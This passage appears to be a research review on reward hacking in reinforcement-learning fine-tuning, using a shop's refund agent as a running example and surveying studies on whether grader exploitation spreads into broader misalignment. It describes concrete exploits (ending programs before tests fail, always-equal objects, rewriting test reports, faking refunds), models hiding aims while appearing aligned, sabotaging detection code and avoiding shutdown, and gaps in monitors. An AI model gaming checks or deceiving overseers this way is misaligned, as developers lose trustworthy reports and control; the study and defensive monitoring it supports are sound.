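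During training, the shop should score the same rollouts with both the grader and the independent check, perhaps every 25 steps as Mahmoud and colleagues did. If the gap between the scores grows, staff can compare high-scoring replies from early and late in the run, since Wang and colleagues' simple monitor missed exploits because it checked only one step at a time. If the comparison turns up a suspicious feature, staff can count how often it appears at several checkpoints, return to a checkpoint from before it became more common, and fix the grader. If a monitor affects the reward, the shop should retest it on the saved exploits, because Wong and colleagues' probe lost nearly half its sensitivity in a run that looked normal.

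After training, the shop should use the independent check to choose which checkpoint to keep. Staff should also compare the old and new agents' replies without knowing which is which and without using the rubric, since a rubric can hide a loss of quality. The shop should then test the agent with any known loophole closed. Wong and colleagues did this by renaming the test function, so that a policy that had learned to replace `run_tests()` gained nothing.

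Nearly all this evidence comes from small models that write a single reply. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the policy didn't reason before answering. A refund agent could spread an exploit over twenty steps that each look harmless, and a monitor reading short excerpts might miss it. An agent that reads training logs would have to search much longer rollouts, and its false-alarm rate is unknown even for short ones. It is also unclear whether penalties tested on small models would restrain a capable agent that can work out what the monitor looks for.

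## Whether exploiting a grader changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

If the shop misses an exploit during training, its refund agent gets worse at refunds. On one view, the harm is limited to refunds, because an agent that has learned to write "your refund is on its way" has learned a trick that helps it with only one grader. On another view, training that rewards cheating also strengthens traits that go with cheating, such as dishonesty. The agent might then mislead customers or resist oversight in work that no grader scored, which would concern users and the platform that hosts the model as well as the shop.

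The second view is based on a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, often worse, kinds in unrelated settings.

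### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether reward hacking has the same effect. They told a pretrained model about three ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training on invented documents. The model could end the program before any test failed, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a file that rewrites the test report. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these exploits.

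After the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on tests unrelated to the training tasks changed in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, 50% of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. It also tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking in 12% of the cases where they had it work on that code.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from exploiting the graders. The second was to make safety training more varied. Standard safety training, based on chat prompts, made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned on agentic tasks. The third was to tell the model during training that exploitation was acceptable. This cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to exploit the graders almost every time.

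### Why permission might help

Researchers call the third remedy inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such instructions. One tells the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps the developers understand their environments. A milder one says the only goal is to pass the grading script. The developer removes the instruction when training ends.

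The proposed explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with bad intentions. When a model earns reward by cheating against its developer's wishes, training strengthens both the cheating and whatever the model associates with it. If the developer asked for the exploit, the same action is compatible with being helpful.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect of permission and tested this explanation. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail, and described the available exploits in the prompt. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned on evaluations such as one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models given permission also cheated, but they scored about the same on these evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

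Jose and Stastny then tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without being trained on the documents or given permission. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how cheating will affect its behaviour elsewhere.

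However, documents could create a new association. A model given documents that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences judged actions this way more often after it learned to hack. This supports the idea that training on an exploit also strengthens traits the model associates with it.

Permitting reward hacking in the training prompt may help partly because the model ties its behaviour to any fixed prompt present in training. But the prompt's meaning also seems to matter. In supervised experiments on cheating programs, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it.

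Giving a model permission to exploit the grader doesn't prevent it from doing so on the trained task. Jose and Stastny note that permission can speed up exploitation, so the shop would still need to fix its grader.

### Supervised examples of harmless cheating

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless cheating also spreads. They wrote over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated scoring method on low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The models learned to game other tasks too. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misalignment, such as trying to avoid being shut down, but not all the models did.

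Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the training on newer open models. The second column below gives each model's tendency to game a metric after training, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other columns give the share of misaligned answers to eight open questions.

| Model | Gaming after training | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.4 | 12.0% | 30.4% |
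| Gemma 4 31B | 80.7 | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 44.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three models learned to game metrics, but only Qwen became clearly more misaligned. Gemma gamed them as much as Qwen did, so the amount of gaming doesn't explain the difference between them. The prompts in the last two columns asked for the gaming behaviour, so those rates don't show how the models would answer an ordinary user.

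Results from supervised training may also overstate the risk from reinforcement learning, because the training examples can contain text that the model would almost never have written itself. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 or by another model, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later used that prompt with unrelated questions, about 12% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training data and about 22% if the other model had. Both versions used supervised training, so the test only partly imitates reinforcement learning.

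### Planted exploits and exploits the policy finds

Anthropic's model and Jose and Stastny's learned about the exploits from people. An open replication of Anthropic's experiment, with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, also supplied this knowledge but got less consistent results. The models learned to cheat reliably when the prompt described the exploits, but misalignment rose only in some runs, and much of the rise came from the test about framing a colleague. Giving the models permission to cheat had no measurable benefit, though misalignment was low enough that a benefit would have been hard to see. In some models, the documents about reward hacking raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so giving a model this knowledge can itself affect the result.

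In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained open models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, on programming problems with incomplete tests and let the models find the exploits themselves. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model could explain that a faulty program would pass the tests, and how often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The first measure accounted for 77% of the variation in the second. Both rose during training, so they could have a common cause. The first started rising about 45 steps earlier, which makes it a possible warning sign but doesn't prove that it caused the misalignment.

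Another group trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a much more varied set of exploitable coding tasks, again without describing the exploits. Among other tricks, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success. Both models also cheated more on some new tasks, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so a general resistance to misalignment doesn't explain their low scores.

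| Policy | How it learned of the exploits | Misalignment on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Prompt or documents | Large rise |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear rise |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Inconsistent rise |
| Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Found them in training | Rose with the ability to explain exploits |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Found them in training | Almost none |

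Planting knowledge of the exploits therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the two largest effects came from models that had been told about them. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and tests, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The group that trained Kimi and GPT-OSS also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called reward hacking evil. Under the association theory, cheating despite that prompt should have increased misalignment, but the prompt had almost no effect, and the models never mentioned it.

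The evidence that exploitation spreads to other graders is stronger. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to tamper with tests in their arithmetic game also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems, though less on the harder set. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning GPT-OSS models on some exploits made them use others they hadn't trained on. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. A company that retrains its refund agent for a second job could therefore start with a model that already tends to cheat.

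### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model may get a low misalignment score only because the test prompts don't resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them as Python strings, which resemble the coding data.

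Safety training afterwards reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. Inoculation prompts were not a complete fix either, because the prompt itself could bring the misalignment back. In some models, a harmless prompt with similar wording or a prompt with the opposite meaning could also do this. In GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, only the exact inoculation prompt did.

This matters for a fine-tuned agent because the conditions it works in usually resemble those it was trained in. The refund agent sees the same system prompt, tools and kinds of complaint in training and at work. If its misalignment depends on such cues, a general safety questionnaire could miss behaviour that customers would see every day.

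### What changes with a developer's own grader

Developers' runs are usually shorter than a frontier lab's, but this gives little protection. Jose and Stastny trained for only 24 steps, less than half as many as OpenAI's test on financial reports. Their policy started with knowledge of the exploits, though, and honest work hardly ever earned reward. A policy that has to find an exploit will usually need longer. Beigi and colleagues' main model took about 164 steps to begin cheating regularly.

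Once every rollout cheats successfully, GRPO has nothing more to reinforce. In Jose and Stastny's document-trained models, misalignment stopped rising at about that point. Most of the harm may therefore come while cheating is spreading, and training for longer after that may add little.

Emergent misalignment is by definition a result of narrow training, so a narrow task isn't obviously safer than a broad one. The Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment had the most varied exploits and produced the least misalignment.

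The best reason to expect less spread is that many exploits of a developer's grader involve only formatting. If the association theory is right, an exploit must resemble cheating to strengthen the traits linked with cheating. An agent that opens every reply with an apology because this raises its score is doing something that has little to do with deceit. Marking an order as refunded without paying anyone is much closer to fraud. None of the reinforcement learning experiments above compares these two kinds of exploit.

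An exploit can also become more deliberate as training continues. Beigi and colleagues asked their model about a fixed set of programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. At step 40, it defended 82% of them as correct. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

Fixing the grader at that stage may hide the problem. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a correct grader, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After they restored the flawed grader, regular cheating returned within 22 steps. This is another reason to return to an earlier checkpoint after finding a serious exploit, as well as repairing the grader.

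### What platforms check

Hosted platforms test fine-tuned models for harmful content. OpenAI screens the training and test data once a customer starts a job, then assesses the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. It also tells customers to run their own tests. Microsoft's March 2025 documentation described a similar process, in which Microsoft checks the training data and tests the finished model for harmful responses.

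Such checks could catch a model that recommends poison or praises Nazis. But OpenAI's list has no category for sabotage, tampering with tests or misleading a developer about finished work, the behaviours that Anthropic's experiment gives the most reason to worry about in agents. Screening the data also won't help much when the complaints are harmless and the policy learns the bad behaviour from its own rollouts.

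### An experiment on a hosted service

Researchers could settle much of this by training a refund agent on a hosted service with ordinary settings and without telling it about any exploit. AWS's SageMaker would suit the purpose because researchers could keep the weights and study even a model that a platform might refuse to deploy. GPT-OSS 120B is available there, but the study would need a second model family because GPT-OSS showed so little misalignment in earlier work. Each model would train on the same complaints under four conditions:

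- a grader that checks the payment ledger
- a grader that also rewards a stock phrase
- a grader that reads an order status the agent can change without paying anyone
- the same status grader, with a prompt that permits exploitation during training

Each condition needs several runs, because two runs with the same settings can end differently. If researchers compare average scores between two conditions with an exact permutation test, three runs of each cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. Five runs of each can give a p-value as low as 0.008.

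The researchers would then test every copy on new graded tasks, on unrelated questions, and on agentic work that offers a chance to deceive or sabotage. They should run each test with and without the agent's usual system prompt and tools, and have people who don't know the condition check the verdicts. They should also run the platform's own safety check on every copy to see whether it blocks the ones whose behaviour changed. If only the agents that faked refunds became misaligned, developers could worry less about formatting tricks. If no agents became misaligned, despite cheating in most rollouts, exploitation in such runs would look like a quality problem.
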